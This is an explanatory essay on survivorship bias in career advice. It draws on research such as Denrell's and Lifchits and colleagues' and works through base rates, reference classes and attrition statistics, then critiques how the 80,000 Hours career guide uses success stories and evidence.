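# Survivorship Bias in Career Advice

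## How learning only from successful people misleads

Survivorship bias is the error of drawing conclusions from those who came through a selection process while ignoring those who did not. Career advice is especially prone to this error because it comes mostly from people who succeeded in the career. Interviewers ask well-known novelists how to become a novelist, but they seldom ask someone who wrote for six years, sold nothing and retrained as a surveyor, even though that person also knows something about what can happen to people who try to write novels.

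Writers usually trace the idea to the statistician Abraham Wald, who worked out during the Second World War how to estimate the vulnerability of aircraft from the damage on those that came back. The Center for Naval Analyses reprinted his memoranda on the subject in 1980 as *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors*. Little evidence supports the popular story in which Wald tells officers to put armour where the returning planes have no holes. The American Mathematical Society's *The Legend of Abraham Wald* lists as evidence only the memoranda and two vague mentions in a colleague's memoir.

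The success rate of a path is the share of everyone who tried it who reached the stated goal. If 10,000 people set out to earn a living as musicians and 200 manage it, the success rate is 2%. Some of the other 9,800 may still be trying. Leavers are people who tried a path and left it, by choice or not, such as a violinist who got bored or one who failed every audition. They drop out of sight, and a success rate that omits them is too high.

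Estimating one person's chances requires looking at the results of similar people, known as the reference class. The choice of group can change the estimate a great deal. In *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021) imagine someone looking up how common it is to drop out of college. A single article gives 57% (students who have not finished after six years), 33% (students who drop out entirely), 43% (dropouts at community colleges) and 2% (dropouts at Harvard). All four can be correct because they describe different people or count different things as dropping out.

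### A habit that makes no difference

Suppose 10,000 people enter a competitive profession. Of these, 6,000 work 70-hour weeks and 4,000 do not, and 2% of each group succeed.

| | Succeeded | Failed | All entrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70-hour weeks | 120 | 5,880 | 6,000 |
| Shorter weeks | 80 | 3,920 | 4,000 |
| Everyone | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Suppose 10,000 people enter a profession and 200 succeed. A journalist who interviews all 200 finds that 120 of them, or 60%, worked 70-hour weeks, and can accurately report that most successful people in the profession did so. But 60% of the people who failed (5,880 of 9,800) also worked 70-hour weeks, so the habit made no difference to who succeeded in this profession.

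Suppose a journalist interviews 200 successful people and finds that 120 of them had a certain habit. A reader deciding whether to adopt the habit needs to know how many people who have it succeed. If 6,000 people have the habit and only those 120 succeeded, the success rate is 2%. The mistake is to treat the 120 out of 200 as if it were that rate. Interviewing more successful people won't correct it, because those interviews can't show how many people have the habit in total.

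A habit can be common among successful people even when those who have it are less likely to succeed. Suppose 9,000 of 10,000 people in a profession work 70-hour weeks and 2% of them succeed, while the other 1,000 work less and 4% of them succeed. That gives 180 successes with long hours and 40 without. Because most people in the profession work long hours, 82% of the successful ones do too, even though they were half as likely to succeed as those who worked less.

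What the 60% lacks is something to stand next to. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for turning one of these fractions into the other, makes this exact:

P(success given habit) = P(habit given success) × P(success) ÷ P(habit)

In the original example that is 0.60 × 0.02 ÷ 0.60, or 2%. One can write the same line for people without the habit. P(success) appears in both, so it cancels when one compares them, and a little algebra leaves a simple condition: people with the habit succeed more often exactly when the habit is more common among the successful than among all entrants. Lifchits and colleagues derive this in an appendix, and it means that successes alone can be informative. The catch is that the successes must be a representative sample, and the reader must already know how common the habit is among everyone who tried. (Even then the result is only an association. People who work 70-hour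 weeks may differ from the rest in savings, health or ambition.)

Success stories rarely give a representative sample of successful people, because authors choose whom to write about. Lifchits and colleagues illustrate this with a small made-up population in which a certain feature is associated with failure. Six of the 17 successes have the feature. An author interested in the feature can still pick five successes, four of whom have it, and a reader who sees only those five will think it is typical of successful people. Their real example is Malcolm Gladwell's suggestion, in *David and Goliath*, that dyslexia might help entrepreneurs. The claim that very many successful entrepreneurs are dyslexic rested on one survey with a 7% response rate.

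### When the risk-takers who lost are gone

Long hours have no effect in the example above. In *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003), Jerker Denrell, who studied organisational behaviour at Stanford, examined the harder case of practices that make the people or firms using them do either very well or very badly.

Suppose 1,000 people take a cautious path and all score 50 on whatever scale matters to them. Another 1,000 take a risky path. Half of them score 90 and half score 10, so they also average 50. The 500 low scorers then leave the profession. An observer who looks at those who remain finds that cautious people average 50, risk-takers average 90, and everyone at the top took the risk.

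The visible average would still be 90 if the risky path were far worse. For example, if nine in ten risk-takers scored 10 and the rest averaged 90, the true average would be 18. An observer who sees only the survivors can't tell how many others failed, or how badly.

The observation is partly right, because with these numbers the risky path is the only way to reach 90. Someone who cares only about reaching 90 should take it even after seeing all the data. But an observer who sees only successful people can't see how the risky path turned out for those who failed.

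Krakovsky (2004), writing for Stanford's business school, traces Denrell's idea to a seminar on serial entrepreneurs, where the speaker described them as unusually persistent and good at winning support from sceptics. Denrell noticed that these traits were "also necessary in order to fail spectacularly". Sinking years of work and other people's money into a bad project takes persistence and charm, whereas a person who gives up early loses little. Denrell makes a similar point about the advice to focus on a single core business. Many successful companies did this, but so did Kodak and Xerox.

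Denrell's 2003 results concern firms. The firms that can be observed at any moment are the survivors of a process that eliminated many others. Among these survivors, risky practices can look beneficial even when they have no relation to performance across all firms, including those that failed. Unreliable and uninformed practices look better than reliable and informed ones, and concentrating resources in one place looks better than spreading them. Managers who learn by watching existing firms will therefore hold systematically mistaken theories of management.

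The argument applies to careers only if the practice in question widens the spread of people's results, people with bad results disappear from view more often than people with middling ones, and the observer has no other way of learning about those who left. Krakovsky reports that Denrell extends the argument to individuals because organisations promote managers who perform well and oust those who do not, so an ambitious junior who looks upward sees only gambles that succeeded. That seems right for steep hierarchies, and for acting, sport or start-ups. It is much less convincing for an occupation like dentistry, if most entrants stay and no one strategy leads to fame or ruin.

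Unlike a firm that has closed, a person who has left a career can still answer questions, which makes the error easier to correct. People who leave also go on to other work. A failed actor may score 10 as an actor and 50 as a teacher two years later, so where leavers have good exits, the risky path is less harmful than the example suggests. However, a person can't spread risk the way an investor can. An investor who backs a thousand risky firms gets close to the average of 50, whereas a person with one career gets 90 or 10.

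*A normative theory of luck* (Liu and Tsay, 2023) reviews a 1977 study of Wisconsin school superintendents by the organisation theorist James March. He found that the chances of promotion or dismissal did not vary between individuals. The proposed explanation is that repeated selection removes weak candidates and leaves a group so evenly skilled that chance separates them. The paper also cites an analysis of 8,297 acts on the American Billboard chart between 1980 and 2008. Acts that reached the top 20 could expect their next single to peak at only about 40 to 45, while acts that had peaked between 22 and 30 had the best predicted results for their next single. Neither finding depends on failures being left out of the data, so even when everyone who dropped out is included, the most successful person may be the wrong one to copy.

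Liu and Tsay accept that copying successful people can sometimes make sense. The most successful may be better as well as luckier than others, and people who copy them imperfectly sometimes stumble on improvements. *Nothing Deceives Like Success* (2026) reports less encouraging results from simulations of scientific communities. Simulated scientists who optimised for apparent success came to copy whatever looked successful, and their theories did worse as a result. The paper attributes this to everyone adopting the same few approaches and no longer exploring, which would happen even if the signs of success were reliable. The simulations show that this mechanism is possible, but not how strong it is among people choosing careers.

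### Whether readers correct for the missing failures

Readers may not know how much to discount success stories, because people tend to underestimate how common failure is. Eskreis-Winkler (2026) reports in *The Failure Gap* that people underestimate the number of failures in more than 30 areas of life because failures are under-reported compared with successes. Even when people know about a failure, they can overestimate the chance of later success. In *The exaggerated benefits of failure* (2024), a set of 11 studies, participants overestimated how many professionals who fail an exam such as the bar exam go on to pass a retest.

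Lifchits and colleagues tested the effect of success stories directly. They asked 1,650 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, whether a college graduate or a college dropout is more likely to found a "unicorn", a start-up that investors value at over $1 billion. They registered their design and planned analysis in advance.

Participants were randomly assigned to see five successful founders who had graduated, five who had dropped out, or no examples. Both lists drew on Facebook, Spotify, Twitter, Uber and WhatsApp, which each have a co-founder who graduated and another who dropped out. At Spotify, Martin Lorentzon graduated and Daniel Ek dropped out. The text above each list said that some people think such founders do better, but that not everyone agrees and there are plenty of examples on the other side. It included no life stories or arguments about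 why education might matter.

Participants then answered questions about what they had seen. One question was why these examples were in the table, and the right answer was that someone had selected them because the founders had graduated (or had dropped out). The researchers excluded everyone who got any question wrong or did not confirm that the coming bet would involve founders from a representative database, not the ones on the list. This left 1,317 people: 451 who had seen graduates, 406 who had seen dropouts and 460 who had seen no examples. Everyone remaining in the two groups that saw examples had acknowledged that the examples were biased.

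Participants received a 50-cent fee and chose between an unnamed graduate founder and an unnamed dropout founder, winning another $1 if their founder's company was a unicorn. Of those who had seen a list of graduates, 87% bet on the graduate, compared with 32% of those who had seen a list of dropouts, even though everyone in both groups had just confirmed that their list proved nothing. The pattern is similar when the excluded participants are included, according to the paper's *Supplementary Materials*.

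The sensible response was to ignore the list, because five hand-picked dropouts show that some dropouts have founded unicorns but not how often they do. In the group without examples, 47% bet on the graduate. The graduate list raised that share by 40 points, while the dropout list lowered it by only 15. The stereotype of the brilliant dropout was thus the weaker influence, even though the dropouts listed were generally more famous than the graduates.

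Among people who saw graduates, 85% were at least "fairly confident" in their answers, as were 78% of those who saw dropouts and 74% of those who saw no examples. On a scale from −100 (certain of the dropout) to 100 (certain of the graduate), those who saw graduates averaged 45 and those who saw dropouts averaged −21. The examples mostly changed which answer people were confident in, since most were confident even without them.

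Nearly all participants also wrote a reason for their bet. Three coders, who did not know each participant's group or bet, sorted the answers. They classed 49% of the answers from the graduate group and 32% of those from the dropout group as causal explanations, although the researchers had supplied no causes. One participant thought the dropout "could be a visionary" who thrives on creativity. Another supposed that a graduate with a business degree would have more insight into running a company. Most explanations matched the list the participant had seen, with 85% of those in the graduate group favouring graduates and 59% of those in the dropout group favouring dropouts. Causal explanations were most common, at 66%, in the group that saw no examples, so people evidently invent causes even without them. At most 3.1% of answers in any group suggested that participants were doing what they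 thought the researchers wanted, though some may have done so without admitting it.

### From a bet on a start-up to a career choice

The 55-point effect would be a poor estimate of how much a memoir or commencement speech changes anyone's career. Participants had to pick one of two founders, so even a slight influence could change the choice of someone with no real opinion. Lifchits and colleagues concede that this may inflate the effect, although the confidence ratings suggest that few participants were so undecided. The stakes were also tiny, because the researchers paid out the bonus at odds of 1 in 500, which made the bet worth a fifth of a cent. Someone deciding whether to give up a salary has more reason to think carefully.

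A person choosing a career also has more information than the participants, who knew one thing about each founder and bet moments after reading the list. That person knows their own grades and savings, may have friends in the field, and can often try the work before committing to it. Success stories are only one influence among these. The choice also depends on more than the odds, since someone can know that a path has a 2% success rate and take it anyway because they love the work.

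Lifchits and colleagues expect real success stories to have more influence than they measured, because bestselling books add vivid detail and causal arguments and usually leave out the disclaimer. That is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. It also did not test whether the effect lasts beyond a few minutes, which matters a lot for decisions people make over months.

The finding that the warning failed probably carries over best to career advice. Participants who understood that the list was biased still did not know how often graduates or dropouts succeed, and they had to bet on something with five names fresh in mind. Readers of career advice are in much the same position when they call a story "just survivorship bias" and read on. They have recognised that the evidence is bad but have not obtained anything better, such as a count of the people who tried the same thing and left.

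## How to check a piece of career advice

A reader who distrusts a success story can look for better evidence in six steps, taken in this order:

1. Restate the advice as a claim that doing X raises the chance of Y.
2. Name everyone who tried X, including the leavers.
3. Find their success rate, or at least work out how high it could be.
4. Find out what the leavers did and why they left.
5. Ask what the adviser had that the reader lacks, such as savings, good timing or contacts.
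6. Decide what part of the advice survives.

Most people will lack data for at least one step. They can instead use data on a wider group or estimate a rough limit. If they can't do either, the answer is unknown, and the adviser's story isn't a substitute for the missing data.

Advice to young scientists is a good example. In the *Nature* column *Beware survivorship bias in advice on science careers*, Hemprich-Bennett, Rabaiotti and Kennedy (2021) recall senior researchers who assumed they could do unpaid research for long stretches, even in a very expensive city. A manuscript of the column, *Beware survivorship bias in scientific careers advice*, also describes people who got ahead by working long hours for little pay and now tell others to do the same.

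### The advice to work unpaid or very long hours

Restating the advice (step 1) means saying what X and Y are. For example, the claim might be that a new PhD who accepts six months of unpaid research is more likely to be publishing ten years later than if they had refused. Someone who wants a permanent university post should use that as Y instead, because far fewer people get one than are still publishing. Some advice, such as "believe in yourself", can't be restated like this because it makes no claim about anyone's chances, so the other steps don't apply.

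In step 2, "everyone who tried X" means everyone who did unpaid research hoping to stay, including the person who ran out of money after four months and took a job in insurance. The comparison also needs people who refused to do unpaid research, just as the 70-hour weeks example needed people who worked less.

The ideal figure for step 3 would be the share of unpaid researchers who were still publishing ten years later. That is hard to find, because publication databases don't record who was paying the rent. The next best thing is the rate for scientists in general. Kwiek and Szymula (2024), in *Quantifying attrition in science*, followed 142,776 scientists in 38 mostly wealthy countries who first published in 2000. About a third had stopped publishing after five years and about half after ten. Those who started in 2010 left faster: 58% had stopped after nine years, compared with 45% of the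 earlier group at the same point. The data leave out anyone with fewer than two papers, which probably makes leaving look rarer than it is. (On the other hand, they count as gone anyone who stopped publishing but still teaches or works for a company.)

Where nobody has tracked individuals, totals can still give a rough success rate. *Competition for engineering tenure-track faculty positions in the United States* (Roy, Velasco and Edwards, 2024) uses only the yearly number of new engineering PhDs and the number of professors whose posts are permanent or can become permanent. It divides PhDs by professors and multiplies by 20, for a 20-year career, to get an average of 8.1 PhD graduates per professor. If the number of posts stays constant, only one of those 8.1 can take the professor's place, so a graduate's chance of getting a post is about 12.4%.

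A rate for everyone also limits the rate for people who did X:

P(success given X) ≤ P(success) ÷ P(X)

This follows from Bayes' rule, because the share of successful people who did X can't exceed 100%. Suppose 60% of engineering PhDs work very long hours. Even if they took every available post, only 12.4 ÷ 0.6, or about 21% of them, would get one. However, Roy and colleagues cite a survey in which fewer than half of graduate students wanted a long-term academic career. If only half compete, and 60% of those work very long hours, the 12.4% becomes 24.8% and the 21% becomes about 41%, but most of the people working very long hours still miss out.

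If a field has no such totals, the reader can ask a laboratory what became of the last ten people who joined it. Ten people are a poor sample, but they include anyone who left.

For step 4, Hemprich-Bennett and colleagues recommend talking to people who left science as well as those who stayed. Kennedy herself gave up English literature because she couldn't afford to stay in insecure, low-paid teaching jobs. People who left can say whether they also worked unpaid, for how long, and why they stopped. If many of them put in the same unpaid months as the professor, those months made little difference to who stayed. If they left because they couldn't afford to work unpaid, the professor's success may owe more to money than to dedication.

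Leaving isn't always failure. Kwiek and Szymula review research that attributes leaving to low pay, insecure contracts, workload and hostile workplaces, but also to better offers elsewhere. In one American survey, women were more likely to report feeling pushed out, and men to report feeling drawn to something attractive. A reader who can't find any leavers can ask the adviser who else was in the laboratory and where they are now. If that fails too, the leavers' reasons are unknown, and it would be a mistake to assume they lacked commitment.

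The *Nature* column is mostly about step 5. Hemprich-Bennett and colleagues point out that anyone who can work without pay is financially secure and unlikely to be caring for someone. The manuscript makes a similar point about long hours, which are easier for people who have no disability, no children to pick up and no second job in the evenings. Rabaiotti took six months off after her PhD, living on savings from *Does It Fart?*, a popular book that came from an unplanned Twitter hashtag.

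On their account, the advice persists because people who could afford unpaid work stay, become senior and assume that the next generation can afford it too. People who couldn't afford it tend to leave, so few of them become senior enough to give different advice.

The column is based on its authors' experience, and they write that none of them can represent all aspiring scientists. They give no figures for how common the advice is or how many people leave because of it. The mechanism is still plausible, and it doesn't require the advice to be false. Unpaid work could help everyone who can afford to do it, but advice to take it would still be useless to someone who needs wages to pay rent.

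It is easier to check whether the advice is out of date. Roy and colleagues estimate that an engineering PhD's chance of a professorship fell from 18.5% in 2006 to 10.9% in 2014, then levelled off at 11% to 12%. A professor who got a post in 2006 may accurately remember a job market that no longer exists. When the advice comes from a stranger or a book, the reader can list the money and time it requires and the strain it puts on health, and assume that the adviser could manage all three.

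What remains of the advice (step 6) depends on the reader's circumstances. The evidence here doesn't settle whether unpaid work raises anyone's chance of staying in science. Someone with a year's savings and a nearly finished paper might still reasonably accept three unpaid months with a fixed end date. For someone without savings, the advice is useful only as a warning that funding can run out, which is a good reason to ask about pay before joining a laboratory. Very long hours might help, but the claim that they are enough looks wrong on any plausible numbers. Advice that takes an afternoon to try needs much less evidence than advice that means giving up a year's pay.

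### Where the check goes wrong

Readers who look for people who left a career will also find a selected group, because someone who left for a well-paid job and blogs about it is easier to find than someone who left ill or in debt. *Learning from others' failures* (Bledow, Carette and colleagues, 2017) notes that managers who have failed may keep quiet to avoid looking incompetent.

Leavers may also misjudge why they left. People tend to blame their own failures on circumstances and other people's failures on the people themselves, according to research that Bledow and colleagues cite. A former student may blame the supervisor while the supervisor blames the student, and both may be wrong. It is safer to ask for facts than for explanations. Useful facts include how many months the leaver went without pay, how many applications they sent, and how much money they had left at the end. Similar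 answers from several leavers who don't know each other are better evidence than one gripping story.

People describe a decision differently once they know how it turned out. Denrell told Krakovsky that people treat a decision that turned out well as a sign of "visionary management" and one that turned out badly as "reckless behavior". He thinks they do this even when they know as much about the failure as about the success, so finding people who left the career doesn't remove the bias. Two years of unpaid research will sound like devotion if a professorship followed, but the same two years will sound like denial if it didn't. It helps to write down what each person did, in the same plain words, before looking at the outcome.

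The choice of reference class can also make a rate misleading, even when the data are good. In Roy and colleagues' figures, environmental engineering looks like the most competitive branch of engineering, with 17.3 PhD graduates per professor, or about a 6% chance of becoming a professor. But some universities report their environmental engineers under a joint civil and environmental heading. Merging civil, environmental and joint departments gives 6.3 graduates per professor, or a chance of about 16%.

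The university also matters when choosing a comparison group. *Six-fold over-representation of graduates from prestigious universities does not necessitate unmeritocratic selection* starts from a finding that top-ranked universities produced about two to six times as many faculty members as lower-ranked ones. It argues that when hiring is very selective, small differences in students' average productivity could produce this gap. If so, an exceptionally productive student at a lower-ranked university shouldn't simply adopt that university's average rate. Narrowing the group further doesn't always help, because tiny groups give unreliable rates. A practical approach is to try two or three defensible groups and see whether the decision changes.

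### Whether people learn more from failure stories

In an experiment, Bledow and colleagues randomly assigned 50 social science students to hear five recorded stories in which fictional managers either succeeded or failed. The success and failure versions taught the same lessons. In one success story, an entrepreneur pays for market research, learns that students won't buy expensive coffee and opens a thriving shop in the city centre. In the failure version, the entrepreneur skips the research, opens near the university and has to close within months.

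The students then worked on a case about an advertising agency. Two raters, who didn't know which stories the students had heard, counted how many elements of the training each student applied. Students who had heard failure stories applied 9.35 on average, compared with 7.47 for those who had heard success stories, a difference of about two-thirds of a standard deviation. The failure group had also written down more lessons after each story (3.9 against 2.3), which statistically accounted for the difference. Students who already saw mistakes as useful gained the most from failure stories.

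This was a small study of management training, and it tested people right after they heard the stories. A bigger problem for career advice is that the researchers took the lessons from textbooks and built the correct cause into every story, which real leavers can't do. Bledow and colleagues warn that failure stories may teach the wrong lesson just as effectively. Their result is a reason to expect people to remember a leaver's account, which makes it more important to check the account first.

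Stories of struggle usually end well, which makes them different from stories of failure. In *Even Einstein Struggled*, Lin-Siegler, Ahn and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 402 American high-school students to read about either the struggles or only the achievements of Albert Einstein, Marie Curie and Michael Faraday. After adjustment for earlier grades, those who read about struggles got slightly better science grades. That may be a good reason to use such stories in class. But because all three scientists succeeded, students can learn from their stories that setbacks are normal, but not how often setbacks end a career.

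### What successful people are good for

Successful people are often the best source on what the work is like. A surgeon can describe a surgeon's week better than someone who left in the second year of training. People who got in can usually name the entry requirements, and they show that the route is possible. One success can also refute bad advice. A professor who always went home at five proves that very long hours aren't necessary, though they might still help.

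Their practical knowledge can also be worth money. Brooks, Donovan and Johnson (2018), in *Mentors or Teachers?*, studied inexperienced women running very small businesses in a poor part of Nairobi. They randomly assigned 372 owners to a month of weekly meetings with a successful local owner in the same trade, a month of business classes, or neither, according to J-PAL's *Local Mentorship and Business Training to Increase Profits among Microenterprises in Kenya*. Over the next 17 months the mentored owners reported profits 20% higher than those of owners who got neither, although the gain faded as the pairs stopped meeting. The classes had no effect on profits. The mentored owners did better mainly by cutting costs, often by switching suppliers.

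This design avoids survivorship bias in judging the advice because the researchers measured what happened to the people who received it. But they didn't test mentors whose businesses had failed, and those mentors might also have known the cheap suppliers.

The most successful person may not give the best advice. For *Tips From the Top* (2022), Levari, Gilbert and Wilson had 100 people play a word game and write advice for future players. They then ran the game with 2,085 new players, some of whom got tips from a randomly chosen adviser. The Association for Psychological Science's *Experts Don't Always Give Better Advice* reports that the advice helped, but the best players' tips helped no more than anyone else's. The best players wrote more suggestions, which readers mistook for better advice. The Psychologist notes that extensive advice might have been more useful with more time, and a career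 gives people longer to absorb advice than a word game does. Even so, a competent scientist five years ahead of the reader may be more useful than a famous one, and is more likely to reply.

Success stories can also change what people choose, even when they come without a success rate. For *Gender Differences in the Choice of Major*, Porter and Serra arranged for two successful women who had studied economics at Southern Methodist University in Texas to speak for 15 minutes each in four of its ten introductory classes. Students had picked the speakers partly for their charisma, and neither speaker gave a success rate. The visits raised female students' likelihood of majoring in economics by 8 percentage points, from a base of 9%. The women in those classes who went on to intermediate economics did as well in a standard exam as other female students, so the speakers don't seem to have drawn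 in people unsuited to the subject. Porter and Serra concluded that the cause was probably inspiration, since new information about jobs didn't explain the effect.

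## What the 80,000 Hours career guide does about it

80,000 Hours is a non-profit that gives free advice on choosing a career that helps other people. Benjamin Todd and the philosopher Will MacAskill founded it after a lecture they gave in 2011 led five of the 30 or so people in the audience to change their plans. It is named after the number of hours in a typical career. It now has over 50 staff, who run a podcast, a job board and one-to-one advice sessions. Todd wrote its career guide and published the current edition in May 2026. In the introduction, *Why read this guide?*, he explains that the aim was to use the best available research "rather than our own (highly limited) life experience". A guide written this way should rely less on success stories than most do.

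### Where the guide warns about success stories

The guide covers much of the problem without naming it. The term "survivorship bias" doesn't appear in the appendix on being more successful in any job or in the part on career capital, which is 80,000 Hours' name for the skills, connections, credentials, character and savings that put someone in a better position later.

In the 80,000 Hours appendix *All the evidence-based advice we've found on how to be more successful*, Todd advises readers to ask people who have succeeded in the same path which tasks matter most. He tells readers not to take the answers on trust but to "work out what they actually did to get ahead". That guards against vanity and poor memory, but, as with the 70-hour weeks, it doesn't show how many people did the same things and failed.

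The appendix contains a remedy in a passage about forecasting. Good forecasters often start from a base rate, meaning how often something has happened in the past, and then adjust it for what is unusual about the current case. Todd also notes that awareness of a bias isn't enough to overcome it, which fits the experiment in which people acknowledged that a list of founders was biased but still bet in line with it. He doesn't connect any of this with the advice to talk to successful people.

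80,000 Hours' *Career capital* comes closer to addressing survivorship bias. It says stories like those of Mozart and Mark Zuckerberg are "interesting precisely because they're the exception". As evidence, it says that the average founder of a software start-up is 40, and that a 50-year-old founder is about twice as likely as a 30-year-old to sell the company or take it public successfully. The second figure is the right kind of evidence because it compares success rates among founders.

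Todd's figure for politics is weaker. The 118th US Congress had 150 members in their sixties (3.69 per million Americans of that age) and 37 in their thirties (0.8 per million), and he concludes that a person's odds are over four times higher in their sixties. But he divides by everyone of that age instead of everyone who ran for Congress, and many members in their sixties first won their seats when they were younger.

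The same part also contains advice that could introduce survivorship bias. Todd suggests asking people a few steps ahead how to progress, and thinks it "even better" to ask those who advanced unusually quickly. He later observes that people with unusual success have often been lucky at some point. If so, readers should trust the methods of the fastest climbers least, until someone finds out how many others used the same methods and didn't advance.

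Other pages on the site deal with related errors. 80,000 Hours' *Research process and principles* warns that experts tend to overrate the importance of their own field, since people who think a field unimportant seldom become experts in it. The organisation tries to correct for this by also consulting accomplished generalists. 80,000 Hours' 2013 article *Biases* points out that people judge their chances by how much they resemble someone successful, and so forget how few people succeed. It recommends working out which traits matter for success, measuring oneself on them objectively, narrowing the reference class to similar people, and using that group's base rate. Those steps would catch most of the errors survivorship bias causes, though the article doesn't use the term either.

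### Job numbers against "follow your passion"

The guide's best answer to a success story is its argument against following a passion. 80,000 Hours' *We reviewed over 60 studies about what makes for a dream job* acknowledges that successful people are often passionate about their work. An earlier 80,000 Hours article, *To find work you love, don’t (always) follow your passion* (2016), responded to this point with another success story, that of Steve Jobs, who was passionate about Zen Buddhism before technology and grew passionate about technology as he succeeded. His example shows that passion can follow success, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

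Todd has since dropped Steve Jobs from the argument and now relies on the number of jobs available. In a survey of 500 Canadian students, almost 90% said their greatest passion involved music, art or sport, but only 2.8% of Canadian jobs were in those areas. If just one in ten of the students pursued their passion, about nine in every hundred would be competing for roughly three jobs, and two-thirds of them would miss out. The comparison is crude because it sets one group of students against jobs held by workers of all ages, and students may have better chances than the average worker. But there would be enough jobs only if no more than about one in 32 of these students tried, so the conclusion would hold even if the estimate were off by a lot.

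### What employers can and can't predict

In 80,000 Hours' *How to find the right career for you*, Todd uses a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of many earlier ones, to examine what predicts who will do well in a job. He gives the results as correlations between applicants' scores on various selection tests and their later performance. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and 0 would mean the test was no help.

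| Selection test | Correlation with job performance |
|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.42 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.40 |
| Biographical data | 0.38 |
| Work sample | 0.33 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.31 |
| Match of interests | 0.24 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 |
| Years of job experience | 0.07 |

Structured interviews account for about 18% of the differences in performance and experience for about 0.5%, figures found by squaring each correlation. Todd concludes that even the best methods are "pretty bad", and that people who try to predict their own performance by introspection will probably be less accurate.

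Survivorship bias threatens these numbers too, because employers see only the performance of the people they hire. Suppose a firm tests all its applicants and hires the high scorers. The people it hires have similar scores, so the test seems to say little about which of them will do well, even if it would have separated good applicants from hopeless ones. Psychologists call this restriction of range. The standard correction is:

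R = rU ÷ √(1 + r²(U² − 1))

Here r is the correlation among the people hired, U is the spread of scores among all applicants divided by the spread among those hired, and R is the estimated correlation among all applicants. If r is 0.25 and U is 1.5, R comes to 0.36. The formula assumes that scores and performance are related in the same way among rejected applicants, whose performance nobody saw, as among those hired.

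The correction can also go too far. If a firm gives the test to existing staff whom it hired for other reasons, their scores may vary about as much as anyone's. Raising 0.25 to 0.36 would then inflate the result by almost half. The table comes from a 2022 reanalysis by Paul Sackett and colleagues, who argued that the best-known earlier estimates had over-corrected in this way. Todd deserves credit for using the lower figures, although they also suit his argument that performance is hard to predict.

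The guide also notes in a footnote that people who apply for a job have already judged themselves a reasonable fit. Correcting for hiring accounts for rejected applicants but not for people who never applied. Suitability varies more among everyone considering a job than among those who apply, so someone still choosing between nursing and accountancy may be able to predict more than the table suggests.

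Todd also cites a headhunting firm's report that about 40% of its senior hires had left within 18 months, as evidence that employers choose badly. Some may have left for better jobs, so the figure would have to be broken down by reason for leaving before it could show much about the employers' judgement.

### Questions, predictions and cheap tests

Todd infers from the table that readers should ask people in a field which traits drive success, then assess themselves against those traits. He thinks people with recruiting experience are the best to ask. The advice is sensible, but the 0.42 for structured interviews doesn't apply to it. In a structured interview, an employer rates the candidate's answers against traits fixed in advance. Hearing a list of traits in conversation and then rating yourself is a much less rigorous method. Recruiters are still a better source than top performers, because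 they have met people who applied and failed, and people who got the job and did it badly.

Since any one person's opinion is unreliable, Todd recommends averaging five or more predictions. Averaging cancels out errors that point in different directions, but not errors that all the advisers share. Suppose the true chance of making a living in a field is 10%, and five people who succeeded in it guess 20%, 25%, 30%, 35% and 40%. Their average is 30%, three times the true chance. Including a couple of people who left the field among the five would probably help more than adding another five successful people.

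He also proposes a "ladder" of cheap tests, in which the reader starts with whatever costs least and reconsiders after each step:

1. Read about the job for two to five hours.
2. Spend two hours talking to someone who does it.
3. Spend another two hours getting a friend's outside view.
4. Talk to three more people in the field and read a book or two, which takes about 20 hours.
5. Do a project lasting one to four weeks, or apply for some jobs.
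6. Only then commit to an internship or a degree lasting two to 24 months.

The last two steps are the guide's best protection against survivorship bias, because they give readers their own results, which don't depend on who else succeeded. These results are better evidence of whether someone can do the work than of how many people make a living from it, so the reader still needs a success rate from elsewhere. Todd argues that early failures predict little, which would make a bad result in a two-week project weak evidence.

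The guide suggests that readers stop investigating when their best guess stops changing. This works if their sources are varied, but a reader who talks only to people who stayed in the field may quickly stop at a wrong answer.

### A student in the top quarter

Personal fit is 80,000 Hours' term for how well someone can expect to perform in a job compared with the typical person in it. This comparison is harder than it looks because the typical person in the job has already come through a selection process. As a rule of thumb, Todd suggests that if half the graduate students in a subject go into academia, a student in the top 25% academically could guess that they will be in the top 50% of academics.

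Whether this is right depends on who leaves. Take 100 students, 50 of whom stay, and a student who ranks 25th. If the best 50 stay, the student is 25th out of 50, in the middle, as Todd has it. If staying has nothing to do with ability, about half of the better students leave along with half of everyone else, and the student remains in the top 25%. If strong students tend to leave, perhaps for better pay in industry, so that only 30% of the top quarter stay, the student moves up to about the top 15%. In general:

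position among those who stay = position among all students × (share of better students who stay ÷ share of all students who stay)

The share of better students who stay can't exceed 100%, so Todd's answer is the most pessimistic possible for a given class. It could still be too optimistic if many academics come from stronger departments than the student's own.

A bigger danger is that a reader will mistake the student's rank for their chance of becoming an academic. The rule describes where the student would rank among academics after becoming one. Engineering produces about eight PhD graduates for every professorship that opens up, so if universities hired strictly by ability, a student at the 25% mark wouldn't get a post.

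### The guide's own success stories

Despite its principles, the guide is full of success stories. Todd mentions that Darwin, Lincoln and Oprah Winfrey all failed early and later dominated their fields. Winfrey lost her job as a news anchor, and someone told her she was "unfit for TV".

The obvious defence of such stories is that they only illustrate claims that rest on other evidence, and it mostly holds here. Todd claims that an early failure doesn't prove someone is a poor fit, and a single counterexample is enough to show that. The table of selection tests supports the broader point that people who look unpromising often do well. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, someone who scores below average on a test with a correlation of 0.42 has a 36% chance of performing above average.

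But Winfrey is an example of a much rarer outcome. On the same assumptions, a person who scores below average has about a 0.2% chance of reaching the top 1%, compared with 1.8% for someone who scores above average. A reader who has just lost a job can reasonably take heart from the 36%, but it describes a more modest outcome than Winfrey's career.

Todd treats Bill Gates's story more carefully. Gates had already made sales before he considered dropping out of Harvard, and he arranged a year's leave so that he could return if the company failed. With these details, the story is more about keeping a fallback than about boldness. Todd adds that many other entrepreneurs' stories look similar up close, though this too would need a comparison with founders who kept a fallback and ended up using it.

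The defence is weaker where a story carries the claim by itself. Todd writes that people can usually move into policy work after several months of reading, networking and applying for fellowships, without another degree. His example is Rashida Polk, a nurse for eight years who won a technology policy fellowship and was working on congressional hearings in under two years. "Usually" is a statement about a success rate. The fellowship's acceptance rate would be a start, together with what happened to the applicants it rejected, but Todd gives neither. (He tells a similar story about someone who entered AI safety research after six weeks of intensive study.)

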